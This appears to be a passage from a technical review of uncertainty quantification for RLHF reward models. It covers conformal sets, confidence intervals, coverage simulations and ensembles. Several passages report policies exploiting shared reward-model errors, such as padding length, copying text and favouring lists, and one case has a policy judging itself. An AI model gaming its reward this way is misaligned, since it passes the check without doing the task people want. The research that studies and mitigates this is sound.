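The second step is conformal prediction, which works even if the first policy predicts badly, as long as the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable (their order carries no information). The fourth step needs a model of how people choose. Let $\Delta$ be the average error of that model, which for pairs means the average absolute error in the preference probability. The paper proves that

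$$P(\text{the set misses the true relative rewards}) \le \alpha\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right).$$

On average, the unlisted outcomes have probability at most $\gamma + \Delta$ under the true relative rewards. The set misses those rewards only if this probability exceeds $\gamma/\alpha$. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a miss is at most $(\gamma+\Delta)/(\gamma/\alpha)$, which is the bound.

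Take $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, with a choice model that is off by 2 percentage points on average. The bound is $0.10 \times (1 + 0.02/0.05) = 0.14$, so coverage could fall from 90% to 86%. But these settings make the set almost useless. When the list contains a single winner, the set contains every reward difference of at least

$$\log\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\gamma} = \log 1 = 0,$$

which means only that the winner is no worse than the other response. A smaller $\gamma$ gives a stronger conclusion but makes the guarantee more sensitive to errors in the choice model:

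| $\gamma$ (with $\alpha = 0.10$) | Smallest reward difference for a single winner | Bound on misses if $\Delta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 1.39 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 2.20 | 30% |

A smaller $\gamma$ also leaves fewer pairs with a single winner, because the lists have to contain the actual choice more often.

The algorithm then trains a policy on prompts and responses without preference labels. For each pair of responses, it finds the relative rewards in the set that the policy's implied preferences fit worst, and it maximises the average of these worst-case fits. Taken alone, a pair with a single winner pushes the policy towards the smallest difference in the table, while a pair with two possible winners pushes it towards indifference.

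This explains the bias that the paper proves can persist. More unlabelled prompts reduce random error, but they don't move these targets towards the true rewards. The paper constructs a case in which, for some outcomes of the first fit, the policy's loss exceeds a constant multiple of

$$\frac{d}{n_{\text{opt}}} + \left(1-\frac{2\gamma}{\alpha}\right)^2\left(\gamma+\frac{1}{n_{\text{cal}}}\right)$$

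with probability at least 1/16. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $n_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of unlabelled examples and $n_{\text{cal}}$ the size of the calibration sample. The second term stays the same as $n_{\text{opt}}$ grows. The bias can be small, though. In one simulation, increasing $n_{\text{opt}}$ from 128 to about a million reduced the average loss from 0.00057 to 0.000027, close to the level at which it would stop falling.

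The experiments on language models show modest benefits. On HelpSteer2, a set of human comparisons, a model with 0.5 billion parameters was 59.7% accurate, compared with 58.4% under ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). The difference is 16 of the 1,200 test pairs. If the two policies disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, as large as the difference. In the same test, about two thirds of pairs had two possible winners at the 90% level.

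With an 8-billion-parameter model and rankings of six responses, accuracy was 66.6% against 66.5%. The new method's ranking sets were 2.8% smaller on average when calibrated to the same nominal level.

The new method had its clearest advantage when the experimenters flipped 20% of the training labels. Between the fourth and eighth pass over the data, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while the new method's stayed near 57.4%. Limiting the size of the preferences a policy can learn evidently reduces overfitting. A simpler limit might do the same, so this result doesn't show that the conformal sets are needed.

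### Intervals for single rewards

A developer who picks the best of several responses needs to know how uncertain each reward is. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derive confidence intervals for this purpose. Their model allows for differences in labelers' reliability by multiplying the reward difference between two responses by a number that depends on the labeler's age, education and other characteristics. With a reward difference of 1, a labeler whose number is 2 prefers the better response 88% of the time, and one whose number is −1 prefers it 27% of the time.

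Their algorithm alternates between updating the reward weights and updating the reliability weights. If it starts close enough to the truth and runs long enough, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, and the 95% interval for a reward is

$$\hat\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi(x,y)^{\top} S^2\, \phi(x,y)}{n}}.$$

The matrix $S^2$ includes the extra uncertainty from estimating reliability. The theory assumes a fixed number of features, while the application has 2,048 features and about 34,000 training comparisons.

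The lower end of the interval equals the worst case over an ellipsoid of weights, so choosing the response with the highest lower end is also a worst-case method. But an ellipsoid with a radius of 1.96 standard errors has 95% coverage only for one reward at a time. To cover all 2,048 weights at once, the radius must be about 46 standard errors, or 24 times as large. The interval also depends on the origin chosen for the features, for the same reason that the choice of $v$ matters in Zhu and colleagues' method.

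Liu and colleagues also give an interval for the difference in reward between two responses, which they use to compare language models. They treat the errors in the two rewards as independent because different language models wrote the responses, so they add the two variances. But both rewards come from the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated. If two responses have identical features, the difference is known to be zero, yet their formula gives an interval of positive width. The correct variance uses the difference in features, $\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')$.

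The difference matters in practice. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the published interval runs from −1.14 to 1.18. Across 805 prompts, one language model had only six more wins than the other, with inconclusive comparisons counted as ties. Shorter intervals might have left fewer ties.

### Choosing a value between the extremes

When the developer wants an estimate rather than a policy, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the estimate whose largest possible error is smallest. They treat feedback as exact constraints, for example that one course of events has at least as high a total reward as another, and consider every reward that satisfies the constraints.

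In the paper's example, Alice assigns unknown values to three objects on a road, and the goal is to estimate how much more reward she would get from an agent that always steers right than from one that always steers left. Six pieces of feedback restrict this difference to between −0.62 and 1.02. The algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds these extremes and returns their midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

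When the goal is to report a reward function, this approach can return one that contradicts the feedback. Suppose the feedback implies that either only length matters, with a weight of 1, or only politeness does, with the same weight. The most central choice gives each a weight of 0.5, which matches neither possibility. This is a sensible hedge, but it would be misleading as an explanation.

Rob-ReL accounts for error in estimating how policies and environments behave, but not for mistakes in people's choices. A developer with noisy preference data could replace the exact constraints with a 95% confidence set and again report the midpoint of the range. If the set contained the true reward, the error would be at most half the range.

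### What caution gains and costs

Worst-case training is most useful when the region is narrow for some good policies and wide for the bad ones. If it is wide for all of them, the safest choice is to learn nothing. LatentCP-DPO shows this extreme in an experiment on real prompts with invented rewards, where it removes the conformal constraint and lets the worst case range over every possible distribution of rankings. The resulting policy ordered 50% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing, and had an average loss of 1.95. The policy trained with the constraint ordered 81% correctly and had an average loss of 0.18.

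Even with the constraint, the sets were larger than necessary. In a related simulation with $\alpha = 0.30$, for a guaranteed coverage of 70%, they contained the invented rewards 97.5% of the time. A developer could probably use a higher $\alpha$ and still get reasonable coverage, but would not know how much higher without knowing the true reward.

Liu and colleagues tested cautious selection on up to 128 responses per prompt, with a separate reward model as the judge. Choosing by the lower end of the interval beat choosing by the estimate in 17 of 20 comparisons. These comparisons used the same prompts and responses, so they are not 20 independent successes. For the plain version of the method the improvement was between 0.7% and 2.2%:

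| Responses to choose from | Judge's score, by estimate | Judge's score, by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

As the choice widens from 40 to 128 responses, the score falls by 50.5 points with the estimate and by 50.1 with the lower end of the interval. Such a decline is typical of selection that exploits errors in a reward model. The intervals measure only the uncertainty in the weights, assuming that the linear reward is correct. If the errors come mainly from features that fail to represent what people value, widening the intervals without changing the features would not help much.

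### A region is not a readable list

A developer may never see why a policy trained on the worst case is cautious. In the example of responses A and B, the region contains infinitely many pairs of weights, but the output is only a preference for A. The developer could still find an explanation by looking at each policy's least favourable reward. For B, this reward gives correctness a weight of 0.97 and length a weight of −0.67. B therefore loses because the data are consistent with people disliking long answers, which the developer could test by collecting comparisons of long and short answers.

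The constructions also differ in what their coverage refers to:

| Construction | What the set contains | Target of the coverage statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues | weights on fixed features | all true weights at once |
| Region of Ben Yahmed and colleagues | reward functions in a chosen class | the true reward function, after every comparison |
| LatentCP-DPO | relative rewards of responses to one prompt | the true relative rewards for one new prompt, on average |
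| Intervals of Liu and colleagues | values of one reward | the true reward of one response |
| Likelihood-ratio set | choices of which weights are zero | the true choice of non-zero weights |

A likelihood region can also produce a list of simpler models. It contains a reward with no weight on length exactly when the best model without length has a log-likelihood within the region's margin $c$ of the full model's. In general, it contains rewards from exactly those smaller models with $\Lambda \le 2c$. In the earlier example with correctness, length and politeness, a 95% region for the three weights has $2c = 7.81$. The models with $\Lambda$ below this are the same three that the likelihood-ratio set kept.

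With many features, the two lists differ greatly. For 4,096 weights, the usual chi-square calculation gives $2c \approx 4{,}250$ for a 95% region, while the likelihood-ratio set uses a threshold of 3.84 to test the removal of a single weight. The region must cover all the weights at once, so its list would include nearly every model that drops one feature, even if that feature has a strong effect.

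## Simulations: how often the sets contain the true model

An experimenter who chooses the true model can easily check coverage by generating many datasets from it, building a set from each, and counting how often the sets contain that model. Likelihood-ratio sets reach their stated coverage for normal data. For logistic regression, which is used to fit Bradley–Terry models, coverage is below the stated level in small samples. If the analyst also uses the same data to choose the features, coverage can fall to zero.

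### Logistic regression with few observations

Zheng and colleagues simulated 500 datasets for each of several kinds of model and tested every possible subset of the parameters. These are their results for 12 parameters, six of them zero, at a nominal 90%:

| Data | Observations | Coverage, equal effects | Models in the set | Coverage, decreasing effects | Models in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
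| Normal | 100 | 90.0% | 58 | 89.4% | 241 |
| Normal | 250 | 90.2% | 58 | 88.6% | 101 |
| Logistic | 100 | 80.0% | 97 | 83.6% | 460 |
| Logistic | 250 | 87.0% | 57 | 89.2% | 195 |
| Poisson | 100 | 90.6% | 872 | 89.2% | 1,269 |
| Poisson | 250 | 89.8% | 149 | 90.4% | 598 |

The normal data are repeated measurements of 12 unknown means, with noise of known variance. $\Lambda$ then has exactly a chi-square distribution, so the true coverage is 90% and any deviation in those rows is simulation error. With 500 datasets, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The 80.0% coverage for logistic regression is more than seven standard errors below 90%.

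This shortfall applies almost directly to reward models. The simulated regression has no intercept, so it is the same as a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is linear in 12 features, with feature differences drawn from independent normal distributions. The noise is also realistic, since two people choosing independently with the simulated probabilities would agree about 73% of the time, as the InstructGPT labelers did.

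A developer with 100 comparisons and a nominal 90% set would miss the true model at twice the nominal rate of 10%. A nominal 95% set would be a crude remedy. In the same simulation, it covered the true model 89.6% of the time but contained 148 models on average, compared with 97 for the 90% set.

More data should fix the problem fairly quickly. Coverage would be 80% if $\Lambda$ were about 24% too large. If that excess shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, it is about 10% with 250 comparisons, which implies coverage of 86%, close to the 87.0% in the simulation. With 1,000 comparisons, the excess would be 2.4% and coverage about 89%. This extrapolation holds the number of features at 12.

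Zheng and colleagues describe coverage as close to nominal in most cases and further off when effects are smaller. For logistic regression with 12 features and 100 observations, however, coverage was further off when effects were larger. Coverage for Poisson regression stayed near 90% throughout, so the shortfall does not affect all non-normal data.

Of the 4,096 candidate models, 64 contain all six true features. If each of these survives 90% of the time, the set should contain about 58 of them. For normal data with equal effects, the sets do contain about 58 models, so almost none of their models omit a true feature. The logistic set with 100 observations averages 97 models, so at least 33 of them must omit a true feature. With decreasing effects, the weakest true weight is a sixth of the strongest. Dropping it hardly worsens the fit, so the set keeps 460 models, or 11% of all candidates.

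Hou and colleagues' method, which simulates the noise in people's choices instead of using a chi-square threshold, did not fall short in this way. In two logistic settings, its sets contained the true model in 98% and 99% of datasets and held an average of only 4.3 and 3.1 models. Zheng and colleagues used different simulation designs, so the set sizes are not directly comparable. Coverage was the same before and after the method tested its candidate models, which suggests that the search for candidates caused the few misses. *Model-Free Machine Learning and Inference in High-Dimensional Binary Classification via Repro Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern in two more logistic settings.

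### Three near-copies in one dataset

The 25-variable example of Lewis and Battey, with its three near-identical variables, also shows how much a single list can depend on chance. Variables 1 and 2 have equal effects and are interchangeable in the design, but all four subsets that passed the tests at the 1% level contain variable 2, which makes it look essential and variable 1 look optional. Without variable 2, the model {1} omits a signal of only about 2, usually too little for a test with 24 degrees of freedom to detect. By my calculation, the test would reject {1} in at most about one dataset in ten, and this was one of them. From this list alone, an analyst could reasonably conclude that the data require variable 2, but not that variable 1 matters less.

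### Choosing features and testing models on the same data

Battey and colleagues simulated the harder case in which the analyst must first cut down the list of variables. Only 3 of 400 variables affected the outcome. Those three had equal effects and were correlated with seven irrelevant variables. The analyst kept at most 15 variables and tested every combination of up to five, which is 4,943 models. The table shows coverage at a nominal 95%, with the average set size in brackets. All three columns use Cox and Battey's screening method.

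| Observations, effect size, correlation | Same data for both steps | Split data | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0.5, 0.1 | 2% (4) | 49% (1,485) | 94% (3,097) |
| 120, 0.5, 0.5 | 37% (54) | 93% (1,200) | 97% (2,863) |
| 100, 1, 0.5 | 74% (53) | 96% (248) | 94% (620) |
| 120, 1, 0.1 | 41% (31) | 94% (77) | 96% (332) |

Using the same data for both steps gives small sets that usually omit the true model. With lasso screening, coverage was even lower, at 0% in all four settings, and the sets were almost always empty. A three-variable model was exactly right, so the sets were empty only because the analyst had used the data twice.

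Splitting the data failed in the first setting for a different reason. Screening on 60 observations kept all three true variables only 51% of the time. When it kept them, the set contained the true model about 96% of the time. The analyst cannot see this failure, because a set built from 15 variables that leave out a true one can still contain many models.

With strong effects and 120 observations, splitting the data worked about as well as any method could. If screening keeps 15 variables, 79 of the candidate models contain all three true variables, and a 95% confidence set should keep about 75 of them on average. The split-data sets contained 77 models on average, so they can have included very few models that omitted a true variable.

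The conditional test, which compares noisy copies of the residuals, used two copies here. With eight copies its sets were smaller, but coverage fell to between 86% and 92%.

These are linear regressions with normal noise, for which the F-test on the second part of the data is exact. A preference dataset would have both problems at once. The same split would leave 40 of 100 comparisons for the tests, and Zheng and colleagues found a clear shortfall in coverage with 100.

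Battey and Reid (2026), in *Induced replication and the assessment of models*, tested a variant of the conditional method. This variant measures the angles between the residuals of the noisy copies, converts each angle to a number that should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the candidate model is correct, and combines the numbers into one test. Battey and Reid started with only 15 variables, so they didn't need to screen them. Five variables mattered, and these had correlations of 0.9 with one another and with three irrelevant ones. Over 500 datasets per setting, coverage ranged from 94.4% to 96.8% at a nominal 95%.

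The sets were large, though, with an average of between 460 and 613 false models at 100 observations and between 186 and 270 at 200. Candidates could have at most five variables, so every false model omitted at least one true variable. A set can therefore have good coverage even when nearly every model in it has an important error. Battey and Reid note that, with so few variables, an analyst would gain nothing over the ordinary likelihood ratio test.

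### Intervals for single rewards

The only one of these simulations designed for reward learning is by Liu and colleagues, whose intervals allow for labelers of differing reliability. The true reward was linear in three known features. They generated 2,000 datasets for each sample size and checked the 95% intervals for the rewards of four responses:

| Comparisons | Coverage across the four responses | Average width, for the response with the highest reward |
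|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91.7% to 94.3% | 1.69 |
| 400 | 92.2% to 92.3% | 1.13 |
| 600 | 94.9% to 95.3% | 0.92 |

The simulation error is about half a percentage point, so coverage really was slightly low with 200 and 400 comparisons. The theorem requires the fitting algorithm to start close to the truth. In the simulations it started from random weights, which did not seem to do much harm.

The intervals are wide compared with the rewards. The highest of the four true rewards is 0.42, and with 600 comparisons its interval extends about 0.46 to each side of the estimate. All four intervals would usually include zero, which is the reward of a response whose features are all zero.

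The simulation also had at least 67 comparisons per feature of the response, while the application to language models had about 17. Nobody knows the true rewards in that application, so the coverage of its intervals is unknown.

### What the simulated data leave out

In every simulation so far, the data come from the model the analyst assumes. The experimenter supplies the features, at most a few hundred, and unlimited data would identify the true weights. Liu and colleagues argue in their statistical review of RLHF that inference about rewards must also account for the dependence between observations that data collection creates, and for the effect of uncertainty on the policy trained afterwards. The simulations don't test either issue because they use independent draws from a known model.

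*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deals with both dependent data and a wrong model. It ranks language models by human votes on a platform that uses earlier votes to choose which pair to compare next. If preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking from an ordinary fit can depend on which pairs the platform chose, even with unlimited votes. The paper therefore weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing that pair, so a vote on a pair with a 10% chance of being chosen counts five times as much as one on a pair with a 50% chance.

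They prove that the intervals have the stated coverage in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the platform keep showing every pair with at least some fixed probability. They also report valid inference in partly simulated experiments built from real prompts and responses. The intervals target the Bradley–Terry scores that fit best when all pairs count equally. Weighting makes that target stable, but the scores may still differ from any reward that people would endorse.

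### A simulation for a neural reward model

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for a neural reward model. It would not be especially expensive, because real prompts and responses can be combined with invented preferences:

1. Take a large collection of real response pairs and define the true reward as a weighted sum of a few measured features, such as length and number of errors.
2. Draw the winner of each pair from the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rewards scaled so that two simulated labelers agree about 73% of the time.
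3. Fine-tune a language model on half of the pairs and freeze it.
4. Use the other half to build the confidence sets, and record whether they contain the true reward or the true choice of features.
5. Draw new winners for the second half and repeat step 4 several hundred times.

The network needs training only once. For universal inference, the guarantee holds for any fixed fitted reward, so each repetition only compares two log-likelihoods computed from stored scores. For the likelihood-ratio set, the full model would contain the measured features and the frozen activations, and each repetition would refit the last layer. The rough calculation of coverage for 4,096 features assumed that no feature matters, and this simulation would measure the error in that calculation when some do.

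A test in which the network trains on the same comparisons that define the set requires a new training run for each dataset. With 100 runs, the standard error at 95% coverage is about 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 80% but not to 93%. A network of 0.6 billion parameters, the size of the smallest Skywork model, would be a reasonable place to start.

Two further versions would test the assumptions behind the published simulations. In one, the experimenter removes all responses longer than 500 words from the comparisons, then checks whether the set allows the true reward differences among longer responses. A set defined by the likelihood should allow them, but a list of ten fitted networks might not, because all ten could extrapolate in the same wrong way.

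In the other simulation, the labelers habitually prefer familiar formats, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit this habit without visible error. The experimenter knows both the reward that fits these choices and the reward without the habit, so they can count how often the confidence set contains each.

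## Experiments: reward models retrained on the same preferences

Nobody can measure coverage with real preferences, but experimenters can retrain a reward model on the same data and see how much the result changes. The retrained models are usually about equally accurate on held-out preferences, but they often disagree about which of several new responses is best. Developers sometimes combine such models into an ensemble and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble resembles a confidence set, but it has no coverage guarantee, and all its members can be wrong in the same way.

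### Twenty-five models that differ only in their seeds

*Helping or Herding?*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, is the early reference point for these experiments. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

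The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy on held-out comparisons, and how often two models chose the same response out of 16.

| Task | Parameters | Accuracy | Same choice, different pretraining | Same choice, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 45% | 70% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 39% | 65% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 40% | 57% |
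| Dialogue | 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 41% | 62% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 41% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 44% | 55% |

The models agreed far more often than the 6% expected if they chose at random. But models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time, although their accuracy barely varied. Similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, because two models that are each right on 71% of comparisons would disagree on 58% of them if they never made a mistake on the same comparison.

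The top responses can be nearly tied, so a different choice may be just as good. The scores better indicate how much the difference matters. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average reward rose by 2.21 on its own scale, but by only 1.68 when scored by models from other pretraining runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that made the choice. The share was a fifth for the smallest models, so larger models did not remove the problem.

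Policy training increases the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries from a policy every 2,000 training steps and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar during training, especially between models from different pretraining runs and when the penalty for drifting from the original policy was small. Agreement measured before training therefore overstates agreement on the responses that the trained policy writes.

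### Ten output layers on one network

The ten output layers in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), gave widely varying scores to the same responses. The difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response also varied substantially, so constant offsets do not explain all of the variation. Differences in scale, which leave the ranking unchanged, could still explain some of it.

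It is also unclear how much of the spread comes from the preferences. The team first fine-tuned all of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the preference data. They then froze everything except its output layer, added nine more output layers, and trained all ten (20,480 weights in total) for half a pass over the same data. With frozen features, each layer is a logistic regression, so ten layers trained to completion would normally be identical. Their spread may therefore mostly reflect random starting weights and short training. This objection does not apply to Eisenstein and colleagues' models, which also differ in their features.

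### Starting from a different language model

Christian and colleagues built reward models on two language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, using identical data and settings. They compared how the reward models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "family". With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stopped closing.

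The gap existed before any reward training. In all 21 available pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" over "Love" than the Gemma model did. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That developer used a training method that preserves the language model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

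Christian and colleagues' training runs show that the base model's effect is systematic, because its direction is the same across model versions and sizes. They kept the seed fixed, so the runs do not show how large this effect is relative to that of changing the seed. An ensemble built on a single language model cannot reveal the base model's effect. Its members would also share the bias that *RewardBench 2* (2025) documents, in which reward models rank text from their own base model's family higher than other reward models do.

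### Released models with similar benchmark scores

Public reward models differ in their training data as well, but developers often choose between them by benchmark score alone. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten models ranked between 2nd and 31st on RewardBench. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma) as an answer to the same question about the greatest thing ever. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. The base model explained over a quarter of the variance in these differences.

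Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched directly for disagreement between reward models. They collected responses to 1,000 prompts and, for each of the 45 possible pairs of ten reward models, picked the ten comparisons on which the two models differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family only 24.9%. The models' overall ranking differed considerably from their ranking on RewardBench 2.

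The 24.9% is less bad than it looks, because when two models prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge. The average over all ten models therefore had to be near 50%, and it was 49.9%. The selected comparisons are also extreme cases, and a human judge might have decided some of them differently. Still, a developer can use the method to find the cases that separate similar models without labelling anything first.

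In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but results varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy. One explanation, from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that accuracy depends only on how a model ranks responses, whereas policy training also depends on how far apart the responses' rewards are. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give the policy's usual responses almost the same reward, in which case the policy learns very slowly. A lowest-loss set based on accuracy could contain both this model and one that trains policies well. Log loss would separate some such models because it depends on the size of the reward differences.

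### What ensembles improve

The first results were mixed. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons to label next, and this worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that their models were too alike because all came from the same pretrained model. Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger (2023) had more positive results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, although their preference labels were synthetic.

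Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found that averaging reward models had clear but incomplete benefits. They chose one of 64 summaries with their largest reward models, then used a still larger one, trained on the same preferences, to compare it with a summary from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with the average of five models that shared a pretraining run, and 90.0% with the average of five that did not.

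Policy training is a harder test of the ensemble. The next table gives the judge's average score for dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models. A lower $\tau$, the penalty for drifting from the original policy, lets the policy optimise the reward more strongly.

| $\tau$ | Single model | Five models, same pretraining | Five models, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
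| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The ensemble whose members were pretrained differently delayed the decline and made it much smaller. With the largest reward models, both kinds of ensemble were still improving at $\tau = 0.01$. However, the model used to judge them may overstate this improvement, since it was trained on the same preferences. A separate language model that was not trained on them detected more reward hacking.

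Using the lowest score in the ensemble, which resembles worst-case training over a confidence set, did not beat using the average. On the summarisation task it gave a win rate of 88.3%, compared with 90.0% for the average. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared several ways of combining five evaluators on mathematics problems and also found none that clearly beat the average. Selecting answers by the average of the five gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single evaluator (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

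Banerjee and colleagues also used an ensemble's spread to set the drift penalty, penalising drift more heavily on responses whose scores varied more across the ensemble's ten output layers. They trained 80 small policies this way and 80 in the ordinary way. Only 5% of the policies trained with the variable penalty ended up worse than the original policy, compared with 29% of the others, and the average reward was about the same. But their algorithm multiplies the penalty by the variance of the scores, which averaged more than 4 on benchmark responses, while ordinary training uses a multiplier of 1, so a stronger penalty on every response might have worked equally well.

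Ensembles of output layers take little extra compute to train. Training the first Gemma reward model took 51 hours on four graphics processors, and training the ten output layers took another 7 hours. Ensembles with different pretraining runs work better but require far more compute, unless the developer can use language models that others have already trained.

### Errors that every member shares

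In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. Policies trained against the ensemble with different pretraining, or against three of its five members individually, produced lists about half the time. Several reward models therefore rewarded lists without support from the preference data. Similarly, policies trained to write good summaries doubled the length of the summaries and copied much more of the original text. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

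Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy training moves responses far from that data, and the reward models in an ensemble can all make the same extrapolation errors there.

Mixing models from different developers does not necessarily prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different families judged solutions to mathematics problems, and a policy was trained on the average of their judgements. The policy's accuracy rose and then fell, while the average judgement kept rising. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

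Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores cannot reveal a shared error. Leave aside constants for each prompt, and let member $j$ give a response the score $q + e_j$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e_j$ is the member's error. For any function $h$ of the response,

$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

If every member gives lists an extra point, people may value lists that much, or they may be indifferent and every member may be wrong. The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer has to ask people.

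Shared errors also limit what averaging can do. If $J$ members have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, their average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the errors of ensemble members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even infinitely many members removes only half of the variance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a policy trained on an ensemble approaches the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of members $n$ grows, but only if the members are unbiased. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, four evaluators reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. The true number of independent evaluators could be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared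 by all four.

### Whether an ensemble is a confidence set

A confidence set accounts for how the estimate would vary across datasets, which changing the seed can't show because the dataset stays fixed. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 people preferred one response, every training run that reaches the best fit estimates a reward difference of 0.41, so the ensemble has no spread, although the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.81. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random resample of the comparisons, would reproduce most of that uncertainty.

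Varying the random seed is more useful for a response that nobody compared. If each response has its own reward parameter, training leaves that response's reward at its random starting value. The reward then differs across seeds, which shows that the preferences don't determine it. Bootstrapping from one fixed starting point doesn't show this. But the range of values across seeds reflects only how the developer chose the starting points.

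A developer could vary both the seeds and the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring reward uncertainty, cites several ensembles built this way. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) supports the idea with experiments on employment data, where diversity came from varying both the data and the model's parameters rather than from the number of models.

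Even then, nobody has promised any particular coverage. The usual interval for a reward is the ensemble's average plus or minus a multiple of the members' standard deviation, and the analyst chooses the multiple. Suppose five members have normally distributed errors that average zero, and the analyst uses 1.96 standard deviations. With the members' variance at its expected value, $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, coverage would be:

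| Correlation between members' errors | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | about 93% |
| 0.9 | about 48% |
| 0.99 | about 16% |

The analyst cannot determine the correlation from the scores, and so cannot tell which row applies. Adding members would not help much, since with a correlation of 0.9, coverage stays below 50% however many there are.

Tests on held-out preferences only partly check a model's bounds. *RewardUQ* groups comparisons with similar predicted bounds and checks whether the observed share of preferences lies within the average bounds. Suppose people prefer the first response 90% of the time in half the comparisons and 50% of the time in the other half, while the model's bounds are always 60% and 80%. The observed share is 70%, so the bounds pass, although they never contain the true probability.

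An ensemble also contains only a few members of the Rashomon set, the collection of all models with near-optimal performance. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists retraining with new seeds or bootstrapped data among the ways to find members of this set. A handful of models found this way may all come from the same part of the set, and if the true reward is not among them, they have no coverage of it.

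### What a region around one fit leaves out

An ensemble can still reveal uncertainty that a formal confidence set does not include. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a region such as the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues accounts for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty in what the model learned during pretraining. With enough comparisons, the ellipsoid becomes very small even if a model from another pretraining run would choose different responses.

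Disagreement in an ensemble is also easier to interpret than agreement. If two members rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about that pair, so the developer has a reason for caution and knows where to ask people for more judgements. If all the members agree, they may be right or they may share an error, so their agreement does not show that caution is unnecessary.

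### Turning an ensemble into a lowest-loss set

To get a coverage guarantee, a developer could treat each trained member as a fixed candidate and run one of the lowest-loss procedures on new comparisons. The validation data used during training would not be suitable. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues used theirs to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so a model's accuracy on those data may slightly overstate its accuracy on new comparisons.

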